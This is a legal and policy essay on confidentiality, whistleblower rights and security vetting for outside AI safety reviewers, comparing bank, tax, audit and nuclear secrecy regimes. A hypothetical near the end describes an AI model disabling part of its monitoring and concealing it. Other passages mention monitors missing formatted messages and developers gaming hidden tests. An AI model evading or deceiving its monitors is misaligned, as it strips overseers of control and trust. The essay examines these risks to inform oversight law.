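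Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner and manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used confidential supervisory information for his own investments. Between October 2020 and February 2024 he made 69 trades in the securities of seven financial companies and gained about $770,000. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and to making false statements, which carries up to five.

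A law that banned only disclosure would not have covered Thompson's trading, because he could profit without telling anyone. An AI reviewer could do something similar by selling Alphabet shares after reading that an unreleased Google model had failed a safety test. A confidentiality statute for AI should therefore forbid reviewers from disclosing what they learn or using it for personal gain.

The third leak involved the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. It keeps secret which audits it will inspect so that firms can't tidy up the files beforehand. Brian Sweet took confidential inspection plans when he left the PCAOB for the accounting firm KPMG in 2015. Cynthia Holder followed him to KPMG and also supplied information. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked later plans. KPMG staff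 used the leaks to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived.

In January 2018 prosecutors announced charges against those three and three KPMG partners. Holder pleaded guilty and got eight months in prison. In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. Wada got nine months and Middendorf a year and a day. KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission over the leaks and separate cheating on training exams.

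AI reviewers will also need to keep some secrets from developers. If a developer learned which hidden tests an evaluator planned to run, it could train its model to pass them, and the results would be weak evidence of how the model really behaves. An evaluator hoping for a job at the developer would have a motive to leak the tests, as Wada did when he leaked the inspection plans. The confidentiality duty should cover test plans as well as the developer's trade secrets.

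### Why *Blaszczak* matters

Only Littlejohn's prosecutors relied on a secrecy statute. Prosecutors in the other cases used theft, fraud or insider trading law, and the Second Circuit's *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022) made theft and fraud law much harder to use against people who leak a regulator's information.

David Blaszczak worked for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US government's main health insurance programs, before he became a consultant to hedge funds. Between 2009 and 2014, Christopher Worrall, who still worked at CMS, told him about planned changes to the rates paid for certain treatments. Blaszczak passed the information to hedge fund clients, who bet that the shares of affected companies would fall. A jury acquitted all the defendants of insider trading under the main securities law but convicted them of other crimes, including theft of government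 property and wire fraud.

The Second Circuit first upheld the convictions, then reconsidered them after the Supreme Court's decision in *Kelly*. By then the Justice Department wanted to drop most of the charges, and the court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Amalya Kearse reasoned that CMS doesn't sell its plans and still controls them after a leak, since it can change a rate, delay the announcement or proceed as planned. The leak costs the government no money directly. The planned rates were therefore neither "property" under the fraud laws nor a "thing of value" under the theft law.

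Kearse distinguished two kinds of secret that the law does protect. A publisher's unpublished information can be property because the publisher makes money by selling it. The names of drug informants have inherent value to the police, because a leak could ruin an investigation and get someone killed. Judge Richard Sullivan dissented and would have upheld the convictions.

The Justice Department had already applied its new view to a bank regulator's documents. In 2018 a jury convicted a woman named Aytes of stealing documents from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that set out plans for winding down four banks in a crisis. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and prosecutors appealed. They dropped the appeal in April 2021, after the Solicitor General's office told them the case was not meaningfully different from Blaszczak's. Prosecutors would probably struggle to bring the charge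 against Bansal and Gross today.

The KPMG case had the same weakness, because the PCAOB doesn't sell its inspection plans either. Wada filed a brief supporting the Blaszczak defendants. The jury had acquitted him and Middendorf of conspiring to defraud the United States, a charge that doesn't depend on property, so their convictions rested entirely on the fraud laws. After *Blaszczak*, prosecutors abandoned the case and the two men's convictions were vacated.

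Prosecutors can still charge conspiracy to defraud the United States in some leak cases. The Second Circuit threw out Blaszczak's conspiracy convictions because it couldn't tell which theory the jury had accepted, but it allowed prosecutors to try again. But the charge requires an agreement between at least two people, so it would not work against a reviewer who acted alone.

### A duty with no crime of its own

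Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, prosecutors would have to find another law to charge a reviewer who leaked, and their chances of success would depend on details that have little to do with how much harm the leak caused.

| What the reviewer does | Law that prosecutors might use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a developer which hidden tests the Commerce Department will run | Theft of government property or wire fraud | Under *Blaszczak*, a regulator's plans are probably not property |
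| Sells a developer's compute estimate to a rival | Trade secret theft | The estimate must qualify as a trade secret |
| Posts the same estimate online as a warning | Trade secret theft | She may not have meant to benefit anyone but the public |
| Trades shares on an unpublished test result | Insider trading law | The result must be important to investors |
| Opens files on model architecture out of curiosity | Computer fraud law | It generally doesn't cover files she was allowed to open |

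Wire fraud is more likely to apply when the secret belongs to the developer rather than the government. Anthropic, like the publisher in Kearse's example, profits from information it keeps to itself. But fraud requires deception, and a reviewer who obtained the estimate honestly and only later decided to publish it may not have deceived anyone.

A legislature could rely on civil penalties instead, as regulators did with Goldman and KPMG. Those firms could afford the fines and had strong reason to stay on good terms with their regulators. But a $50 million fine would take most of the money METR recently raised, and would probably close a smaller evaluator.

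Because section 7213 bans the disclosure itself, Littlejohn's prosecutors faced no dispute about property. He appealed only his sentence, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether a tax return has economic value to the government.

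## Would a criminal duty stop reviewers from reporting danger?

A criminal confidentiality duty copied unchanged from bank law would stop most AI reviewers from warning the public. Bank examiners report to a regulator that seldom publishes their findings, but METR and similar reviewers publish their conclusions, which is much of the reason for giving them access to a developer. Fear of prosecution would also suppress lawful reporting, because a reviewer unsure whether a finding revealed a protected detail would have good reason to leave it out.

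Congress could answer much of this objection by writing exceptions into the statute, but it would have to include them from the start. Under federal whistleblower law, an employee who breaks a secrecy rule to expose a danger can lose protection simply because Congress, not an agency, wrote the rule.

### The argument over bank secrecy

In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, Peter Conti-Brown, who co-wrote a history of US bank supervision, writes that agency lawyers refused to share supervisory records with him and other scholars. Some of the information was more than 100 years old, and other records had been deliberately destroyed. He argues that the secrecy also hurts bank customers, because examiners often choose not to disclose the harmful practices they find.

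Investors also go without important information because bank regulators treat supervisory findings and ratings as confidential. In June 2023, 18 large banks overseen by the Federal Reserve had 221 unresolved supervisory findings, up from 157 a year earlier, and about half lacked a satisfactory rating, according to Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024). Securities law typically requires companies to disclose information this important.

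Secrecy can protect the regulators as well. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, who say they usually disagree about policy, agree in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* that outsiders can't tell whether bank supervisors have grown too close to the banks, are pursuing political goals of their own, or are doing good work. In a letter quoted by the law firm Cooley, Andrew Tyrie, then chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, feared that silence would be convenient for regulators as well as commercially useful to companies. The same could happen in AI if a regulator overlooked a dangerous model, since both the regulator and the company that built the model would prefer to keep the reviewer's file secret.

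Defenders of secrecy answer that bank supervision depends on frank, informal exchanges. Brookings quotes a court decision that describes how the regulator repeatedly comments and the bank responds. *Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014), an article in a Harvard law journal, compares supervision to diplomacy, which governments also conduct partly in private.

The other traditional defense of secrecy is that it protects financial stability. Margaret Tahyar, one of the three critics above, acknowledged this argument in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, but said the old balance between secrecy and accountability had become "untenable". She cited an increase in leaks of supervisory information as one sign (Tahyar 2019). If she is right, a very strict secrecy law for AI might lead to more leaks, because reviewers would have no lawful way to say what they had found.

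In January 2020, the European Central Bank began publishing some of this information, the extra capital that supervisors require from individual banks. A study summarized in Oxford Law Blogs' *The Bright Side of Transparency* (2021) concluded that the disclosure had benefited European financial markets. The ECB released a number for each bank, not the examiners' notes behind it, so the study is better evidence for publishing conclusions than for publishing raw files.

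Conti-Brown's proposals for US banks include publishing final ratings or redacted examination reports, and releasing everything else after a delay. The Fed already releases its monetary policy deliberations after five years. Under a similar rule, an AI reviewer could publish her verdict immediately and the evidence behind it later.

### Who could publish the Silicon Valley Bank files?

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published 25 documents about its supervision of the bank, including material that its rules normally keep confidential. The Fed's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* lists a November 2021 letter on the bank's liquidity planning, a May 2022 letter on its governance and risk management, and a briefing for the Fed's Board on rising interest rates, dated less than a month before the failure.

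Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a Senate committee that the Fed was sharing the records because the bank's disorderly failure had posed a risk to the financial system, according to Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023). The Board decided that a substantial public interest outweighed the need for secrecy. Neither the bank nor the examiners who wrote the 2021 letter had the power to make that decision, and depositors saw the letter only when it was too late to move their money.

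The Fed had some reason to wait, since publishing the letter earlier might have started a run. But it also chose which documents to release while its own performance was in question. The Federal Reserve (2023) described the accompanying report as an unflinching self-assessment that covered its own role in the failure. That is to its credit, but a more defensive Board could have kept the documents secret. If an AI law gave the Commerce Department sole power to publish, a reviewer's warning might also stay secret until after a disaster.

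### How a statute can remove protection

Federal employees can sometimes take a warning to the public without waiting for their agency. Section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids agencies to punish an employee for revealing what she reasonably believes is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She loses this protection if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law", or if an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs.

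The U.S. Supreme Court explained what "law" means in that exception in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals on a plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it texted Robert MacLean, a marshal in Las Vegas, that all overnight missions from the city were canceled until early August. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean called the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security. After an agent there said nothing could be done, MacLean told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the TSA put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story.

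The agency fired him in 2006, after he admitted being the source. Its regulations banned the disclosure because they covered details of air marshals' deployments and missions, but the Court ruled for MacLean, seven to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in section 2302, so "law" alone did not include regulations. Otherwise, an agency could defeat the whistleblower statute by adopting a regulation against whistleblowing.

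The government also relied on the statute behind the TSA's regulations. That statute required the agency to ban disclosures it judged harmful to transportation security. Roberts concluded that the statute authorized the TSA to ban disclosures but did not itself ban any.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed with the majority about regulations but thought the statute itself prohibited the disclosure. She pointed out that the case would probably have been decided the other way if Congress had added a few words, such as "and such disclosures are prohibited".

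Suppose a Commerce Department regulation barred federal AI evaluators from revealing how the department handled safety warnings. An evaluator who told the public that the department had ignored a warning could rely on *MacLean* to keep her job. If Congress put the same ban in a statute, she could lose that protection, even though the information and the danger would be the same. A drafter who only wanted to make the duty look more serious could remove the protection by accident.

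A clearly drafted confidentiality statute is more likely to remove whistleblower protection. The appeals court in MacLean's case held that a statute must be specific, for example by setting particular criteria or naming the types of information to withhold. The Supreme Court didn't decide that point. If courts follow the appeals court, a vague ban on revealing "safety evidence" might leave whistleblower protection intact, while a careful list of what must be withheld would remove it. The list is otherwise fairer to reviewers, so the better solution is to keep it and add an express exception for whistleblowers.

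*MacLean* would be less helpful to a federal evaluator who published a developer's secrets. MacLean revealed his own agency's plans, but the evaluator would be revealing a company's confidential information, which a statute, the Trade Secrets Act, already forbids federal employees to disclose. The government would argue that the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" and would have a good chance of winning.

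Even when a statute bans public disclosure, separate parts of section 2302 protect reports to an agency's inspector general and to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. They also protect reports to Congress, if the information is unclassified. These provisions protect an employee's job but do not expressly give her immunity from prosecution, so a new law that makes it a crime to disclose AI safety evidence should exempt such reports.

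The Trump administration is considering much wider use of NDAs for federal employees. Virginia Democrats have proposed letting whistleblowers sue if an agency punishes them for breaking an NDA (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Under the reasoning in *MacLean*, an agency's NDA is not a "law", just as its regulations are not.

Section 2302 does not protect METR's team at Anthropic, because its members are not federal employees. Another law protects employees of federal contractors who report certain dangers to officials, but it would not help either, because METR's agreement is with Anthropic, not the government. Newsroom America notes that a Senate bill to expand contractors' protections appeared on the House floor list on November 30, 2026.

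### Exceptions for private reviewers

Congress already protects some confidential reports of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection covers private reviewers as well as employees.

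This protection refers to liability under trade secret law, so a reviewer could not be sure that it would stop a lawsuit for breach of an NDA or a prosecution under a new AI confidentiality statute. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. He and 12 other current and former AI company employees then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

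Other laws protect people who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite section 2302 and a federal law that protects good-faith reports of hazardous safety or security conditions. They also recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures. Developers would benefit too, because an office with trained staff is less likely to leak their trade secrets than a journalist or an official with no procedure to follow.

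Congress could also let reviewers go directly to its committees. Under section 6103(f)(5) of the tax code, anyone with authorized access to tax information, including a contractor, may give it to the congressional tax committees if she believes it may relate to possible misconduct, maladministration or taxpayer abuse. She needs no permission from the IRS or the taxpayer. A similar provision for AI reviewers could name the committees that oversee the Commerce Department. That would be especially useful if the department were ignoring a report, though the committees might also keep the information secret.

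California chose to protect a narrower group. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. For reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

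The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. SB 53 also does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when a danger is imminent. The institute contrasts California's general whistleblower law with New York's, which covers contractors and reports of danger to the public.

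The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees of AI companies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but the bill was still pending in November. METR's researchers might not qualify as Anthropic's contractors, since they work for METR and Anthropic doesn't pay them. Congress could remove the doubt by naming outside reviewers and subcontractors in the bill.

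### A right to publish

These laws would help reviewers reach officials. To inform the public, a reviewer would also need a statutory right to publish her conclusions about a named company, even if her contract or the confidentiality statute would otherwise forbid it. The right should cover:

- her judgment of the risk and of how well the safeguards worked
- whether the developer followed its own safety framework
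- whether she found a serious incident and whether the developer had reported it
- what access she lacked and whether any redaction affected her conclusions

The reviewer would still have to withhold technical details that would help a competitor copy the model or help someone misuse it. Some conclusions are hard to separate from those details. For example, reporting that "the monitor misses messages in a certain format" would reveal a safety problem but could also help an attacker evade the monitor. An independent official could rule on such passages under a published standard and by a fixed deadline. If the official missed the deadline, the reviewer could publish them.

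The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official review disputed redactions, but neither the reviewer nor the public could request that review. Congress should let the reviewer request it. Perhaps a court or an official whom the president can't easily remove should also make the decision, because Commerce may have its own reasons to avoid bad news about a model it has already examined. A reviewer could choose to submit a draft in advance, and the statute could protect her from prosecution for any passage the official had cleared. Compulsory clearance would give the government a veto over every report.

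### What the Constitution would add

The First Amendment would protect some of this speech even without a statute, but perhaps not enough to reassure a cautious reviewer. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding a newspaper to publish information it had obtained through court-ordered disclosure in a lawsuit. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere. A court might treat a reviewer's access similarly, because she would see the developer's files only through the law or agreement that gave her access.

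A ban that covered more than those files would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that Florida could not stop a reporter from revealing his own grand jury testimony after the grand jury had finished its work. He had learned the information before he testified. An AI reviewer who already knew of a weakness from public research should therefore be able to keep discussing it, even if she later read about the same weakness in a developer's files.

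Signing an agreement with the government would weaken a reviewer's position. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. His work involved national security, so a court might be less strict with an AI reviewer. None of these cases involved private safety reviewers, and they don't settle whether Congress could make it a crime for a reviewer to publish her conclusions.

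The Constitution also limits what a statute could let a reviewer reveal. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising by law to keep them confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress could reduce the risk of such claims by telling developers in advance which conclusions reviewers may publish.

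### An incident the developer wants to cut

Suppose an evaluator from a nonprofit is working inside a large AI developer in California. She finds that a model used by the company's own staff switched off part of its monitoring and hid what it had done. Nobody was hurt. The company has known about the incident for a month but has not told any authority, and it wants the incident cut from her report because describing it would reveal how the company's monitoring works.

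The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) may have required the company to report the episode. Under the law, deception that defeats a developer's monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The company could argue that one episode in which nobody was hurt did not raise the risk enough to count.

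The evaluator can report the incident to the office because SB 53 provides a channel for members of the public. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review hers. The act exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public might learn that an AI model had evaded its monitoring without learning which company was responsible.

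Section 1833(b) gives her some protection if she reports in confidence because she suspects the company broke the 15-day rule. The company could still end her access or sue her for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a term that prevented her from reporting a suspected violation to the state. SB 53 would not protect her from retaliation. Under publication terms like METR's at Anthropic, she could say publicly that the company had redacted too much, but she could not describe the incident if it fell within one of the agreed categories.

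A new criminal duty without exceptions would leave the reviewer worse off, because she might be prosecuted for a report to the state, when today she risks only a lawsuit and the loss of her access. If the law followed the bank model, she could warn the regulator, but the regulator would decide whether the public heard about it, as the Fed did after Silicon Valley Bank failed. An employee who helped her find the logs would also have reason to worry, because OpenAI has dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information.

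The proposed exceptions would let her act sooner. She could send the full logs to the designated office as soon as she reasonably believed there was a serious danger, without first deciding whether SB 53 applied. She could also publish a short statement that a model had disabled its monitoring and concealed having done so, that the company had not reported the incident, and that the company objected to her releasing the details. The official who reviews redactions could then decide how much of the technical explanation to release.

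The company might reasonably ask the reviewer to delay her public statement if other copies of the model could exploit the same weakness. The statute could allow a short delay, perhaps two weeks, while the company fixed the problem. Confidential reports to the government should not have to wait, and the company should not be able to renew the delay on its own. It could publish a reply alongside her statement, which would be important if she had misread the logs.

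The duty of confidentiality would still apply to the logs themselves. If the reviewer posted them online without permission and showed others how to evade the monitoring, her good motive would not bring her within the exceptions, and she could be prosecuted.

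## What does a clearance provide that a confidentiality duty does not?

How much a clearance adds to a confidentiality duty depends on how the information is likely to leak. Clearance investigators look for debts, foreign ties and past dishonesty. A reviewer who posts a developer's logs online because she thinks the public is in danger may have none of these, so she would probably have passed. A clearance is more useful against someone who works for a foreign intelligence service, whom the threat of a US prison sentence may not deter.

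### Leakers, spies, job changers and lost laptops

Screening can exclude a person who has mishandled secrets before, but not one who decides to leak because of what she reads in a developer's files. The threat of prison deters people who weigh the consequences, but it did not deter Charles Littlejohn, the IRS contractor who leaked even though he expected to end up in court. Technical controls can stop a reviewer from copying thousands of transcripts, but she can still remember one alarming result and repeat it. A lawful way to report that result would give her less reason to leak it.

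A clearance helps most against recruitment by a foreign state. An intelligence service might bribe or blackmail a reviewer, or send its own agent to apply for the job. Clearance investigators can check government records that METR cannot see. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) write in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that the government also keeps monitoring cleared people through criminal, financial and terrorism databases. A reviewer who got into serious debt two years after her investigation might therefore come to an agency's attention. A criminal penalty deters a spy less, because she may expect her sponsors to get her out of the country. Logs can expose unusual searches, but a patient spy can open only the files her assignment requires.

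A clearance does little to stop someone from taking knowledge to a competitor, because changing jobs is normally legal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several AI companies could inadvertently pass on know-how. A secrecy law is hard to enforce against inadvertent sharing, so waiting periods and separate teams address the problem more directly.

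Developers can also limit what reviewers learn about a model's design, but withholding documents is not enough. Some tests use log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words. A reviewer who receives these scores may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer could return only the model's text unless a test needed the scores.

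Careless people can have clean records, and Mitch and colleagues caution that vetting aimed at espionage and terrorism may miss negligence as well as financial motives. Laws against willful disclosure don't cover a reviewer who leaves her laptop on a train, though a law could fine her or her employer for storing the files badly. Technical controls help most against carelessness. Charnock and colleagues list encrypted transfers, temporary accounts that shut off automatically, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without receiving a copy.

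Some of the protection people attribute to clearances comes from separate rules that keep classified material in approved rooms and on approved computers. A legislature could impose similar rules on unclassified safety evidence without requiring clearances.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 1,000 people apply to review safety evidence, and 20 of them would sell a secret at the right price. Buyers offer each of the 20 a different amount, spread evenly from $0 to $400,000. Each of the 20 considers a conviction as bad as losing $500,000 and has a 20% chance of being caught and convicted if they sell.

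The expected penalty is 20% of $500,000, or $100,000. Anyone with an offer below that declines it, which removes a quarter of the 20 and leaves 15 leaks. As long as the expected penalty is no more than $400,000, the formula is:

leaks = would-be sellers admitted × (1 − chance of detection × penalty ÷ $400,000)

| Arrangement | Would-be sellers admitted | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected leaks |
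|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening, weak controls | 20 | 20% | $500,000 | 15 |
| Screening that rejects half the sellers | 10 | 20% | $500,000 | 7.5 |
| Logs that double the chance of detection | 20 | 40% | $500,000 | 10 |
| A penalty twice as severe | 20 | 20% | $1,000,000 | 10 |
| Screening and logs together | 10 | 40% | $500,000 | 5 |
| No screening, excellent detection | 20 | 80% | $500,000 | 0 |

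Screening beats doubling detection in this example only because of the assumption that it catches half the sellers. If it caught one in five, 16 would get in and 12 would leak, a worse result than better logs would give.

A harsher penalty prevents few leaks when leakers are rarely caught. If the chance of detection were 5%, as it might be for a secret told over dinner, doubling the penalty would cut expected leaks only from 18.75 to 17.5.

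Screening also turns away honest people. If it wrongly rejected 3% of the 980 honest applicants, it would exclude about 29 to keep out 10 sellers. That could do more harm than good in a field with few qualified reviewers.

The formula leaves out people who ignore penalties. Suppose five more applicants secretly work for a foreign government and plan to leave the country before anyone can arrest them. A longer prison sentence would stop none of them, but a screen could catch, say, four. The case for screening therefore gets stronger as foreign spies become a larger share of the threat, but nobody has published the figures needed to replace these invented ones.

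### Where a confidentiality duty runs out

A promise of secrecy does not entitle anyone to read classified test results, and an ordinary confidentiality statute would not change that. If the National Security Agency tests a model using classified knowledge of cyberattacks, a METR researcher without a clearance cannot see the results, however severe the penalty for leaking them.

Testing an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can raise the same problem inside a private company, because the Atomic Energy Act has a separate category of secret, called Restricted Data, that depends on subject matter, not government ownership. Under the eCFR definition, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a bomb may therefore produce Restricted Data without any government contract.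 Under the U.S. Code, anyone who discloses such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended that injury.

Criminal penalties are also hard to enforce against a reviewer abroad. Congress can make a crime apply overseas, as it did for trade secret theft by US citizens and permanent residents, but prosecutors would still have to bring the defendant to an American court. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. If Congress made leaking AI safety evidence a crime, other countries might have no equivalent offense, so Britain might not extradite a reviewer in London unless it passed a similar law. A US clearance would seldom solve this problem, because the applicant must be a US citizen.

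### When showing a model counts as exporting it

Export rules may also restrict what a noncitizen reviewer working in the United States can see. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If that export requires a license, the reviewer's duty of confidentiality does not remove the requirement.

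For almost two years, the rules contained a specific control on model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. The Biden administration introduced it in January 2025. It initially covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

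That control ended on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule rescinded the Biden framework and removed the entry for model weights. The new rule instead targets foreign companies that use advanced US chips remotely, through data centers in other countries. The rule is interim, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

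Removing the general control doesn't guarantee that a foreign reviewer can use every model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was a letter to that company alone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it required a license for foreign access to the Mythos and Fable models and for transfers of the models themselves. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

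Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a license.

The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS lacked it. One Anthropic customer sued. But a reviewer can lose access long before a court rules, and Commerce can act fast. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told a House committee the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

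Congress could protect foreign reviewers by exempting people on an official register from such orders, much as the second letter exempted trusted partners' staff. The exemption might exclude model weights and information about weapons, where requiring a license could still make sense.

### Nuclear safeguards information

The rules protecting nuclear plants' detailed security information fall between a secrecy law alone and a clearance. The information is unclassified, but disclosing it can be a crime, and most people must pass a background check before they read it. Congress created this category, called safeguards information, in 1980, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, administers it.

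eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what it covers, including security plans, alarm layouts, and the size and arrival times of forces that would respond to an attack. It also covers the parts of an inspection report that reveal uncorrected weaknesses. After the plant corrects a weakness, the information may become public, but only after an assessment of whether its release would endanger plants with similar security. The same approach would suit a way past a model's safeguards, which may stay dangerous after one developer has fixed it if other models have the same flaw.

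A person who wants access must:

- have an established need to know the information
- go through an FBI criminal history check
- be trustworthy and reliable, based on a background check or another method the NRC has approved

The private company that runs the plant takes the fingerprints, reviews the FBI results and decides whether to grant access, according to FindLaw. Some people, such as certain officials, are exempt from the checks because of their jobs. The access rule does not require US citizenship.

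The same rule requires people to lock unattended documents in a secure container and to handle the information on computers that have no connection to a network open to unauthorized users. The first page of each document gives the name of the person who decided that it needed protection and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions.

Under the U.S. Code, the duty applies to "any person", whether or not they are licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A willful violation carries up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An AI law with the same penalties would punish a reviewer who sold a safeguard bypass to a foreign government much more severely than one who posted it as a warning.

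Congress also limited the secrecy. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public, and it must justify each new regulation to Congress. Courts can review whether particular information qualifies for protection. The law does not authorize the NRC to withhold anything from the responsible congressional committees.

A nuclear operator decides whom to trust with its own security plans. An AI law should give that decision to Commerce, because a developer could reject reviewers it expected to criticize it. Developers and reviewers would also disagree about which files a reviewer needs. In NRC hearings, the presiding officer settles such disputes, and an AI law could give the job to a similarly neutral official.

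An isolated computer would be enough for reading a description of a bypass, but not for running long experiments on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues suggest secure enclaves (protected computing environments) and other tools that let reviewers work on a model without exposing it. They acknowledge that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

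Commerce would also learn little about recruitment by a foreign state from an FBI criminal history check. Mitch and colleagues propose a tailored investigation that would look for ties to foreign intelligence agencies without leading to a clearance. It could cover foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal authority and procedures. They also describe a simpler pass-fail check against government databases. Chemical plants once had to screen workers against a terrorism watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. That is some evidence that a limited check can find people whom an employer would miss, but it doesn't show how many spies the check would catch.

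### Which evidence needs which protection?

A foreign government would badly want some safety evidence but have little use for the rest. Some evidence also becomes harmless once the developer fixes the flaw it reveals, while a stolen model remains usable. No law yet divides AI evidence this way, so the sorting below is a judgment based on these two differences.

| Evidence | Main danger from a leak | Protection it plausibly needs |
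|---|---|---|
| Governance records | Embarrassment, loss of privacy, trading on inside information | Confidentiality duty |
| Full risk reports | Help to competitors; a guide to the model's weak points | Confidentiality duty and secure storage, with the most dangerous passages in a separate annex |
| Incident transcripts | Exposure of private data or a working attack | Confidentiality duty and monitored computers; a background check while the flaw remains open |
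| Safeguard designs | Help in getting past the safeguards | A system like safeguards information |
| Details of weapons-related tests | Help in building or using a weapon | The same system plus a check for foreign ties; a clearance for anything classified |
| Model weights | A copy that others can run and alter | No copy for the reviewer; controlled access on the developer's systems |

Governance records show who approved a model's release and whether the company followed its own safety framework. Disclosing them may embarrass executives or move a share price, but it would seldom help anyone carry out an attack, so a background check for every reader would cost more than it was worth. The records do name employees whom a foreign intelligence service might approach, which could justify stricter treatment, but removing names that the reviewer doesn't need would reduce that risk more cheaply.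 The argument for looser treatment is stronger, because a developer should not be able to use criminal law to hide that it ignored its own rules.

A full risk report mixes harmless and dangerous material, so no single level of protection suits all of it. The compute estimate in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report would interest competitors but would not help anyone defeat a safeguard. If a report also described a working bypass, the developer should move the bypass to an annex with tighter access. Otherwise, one dangerous paragraph could keep most reviewers from reading 180 pages.

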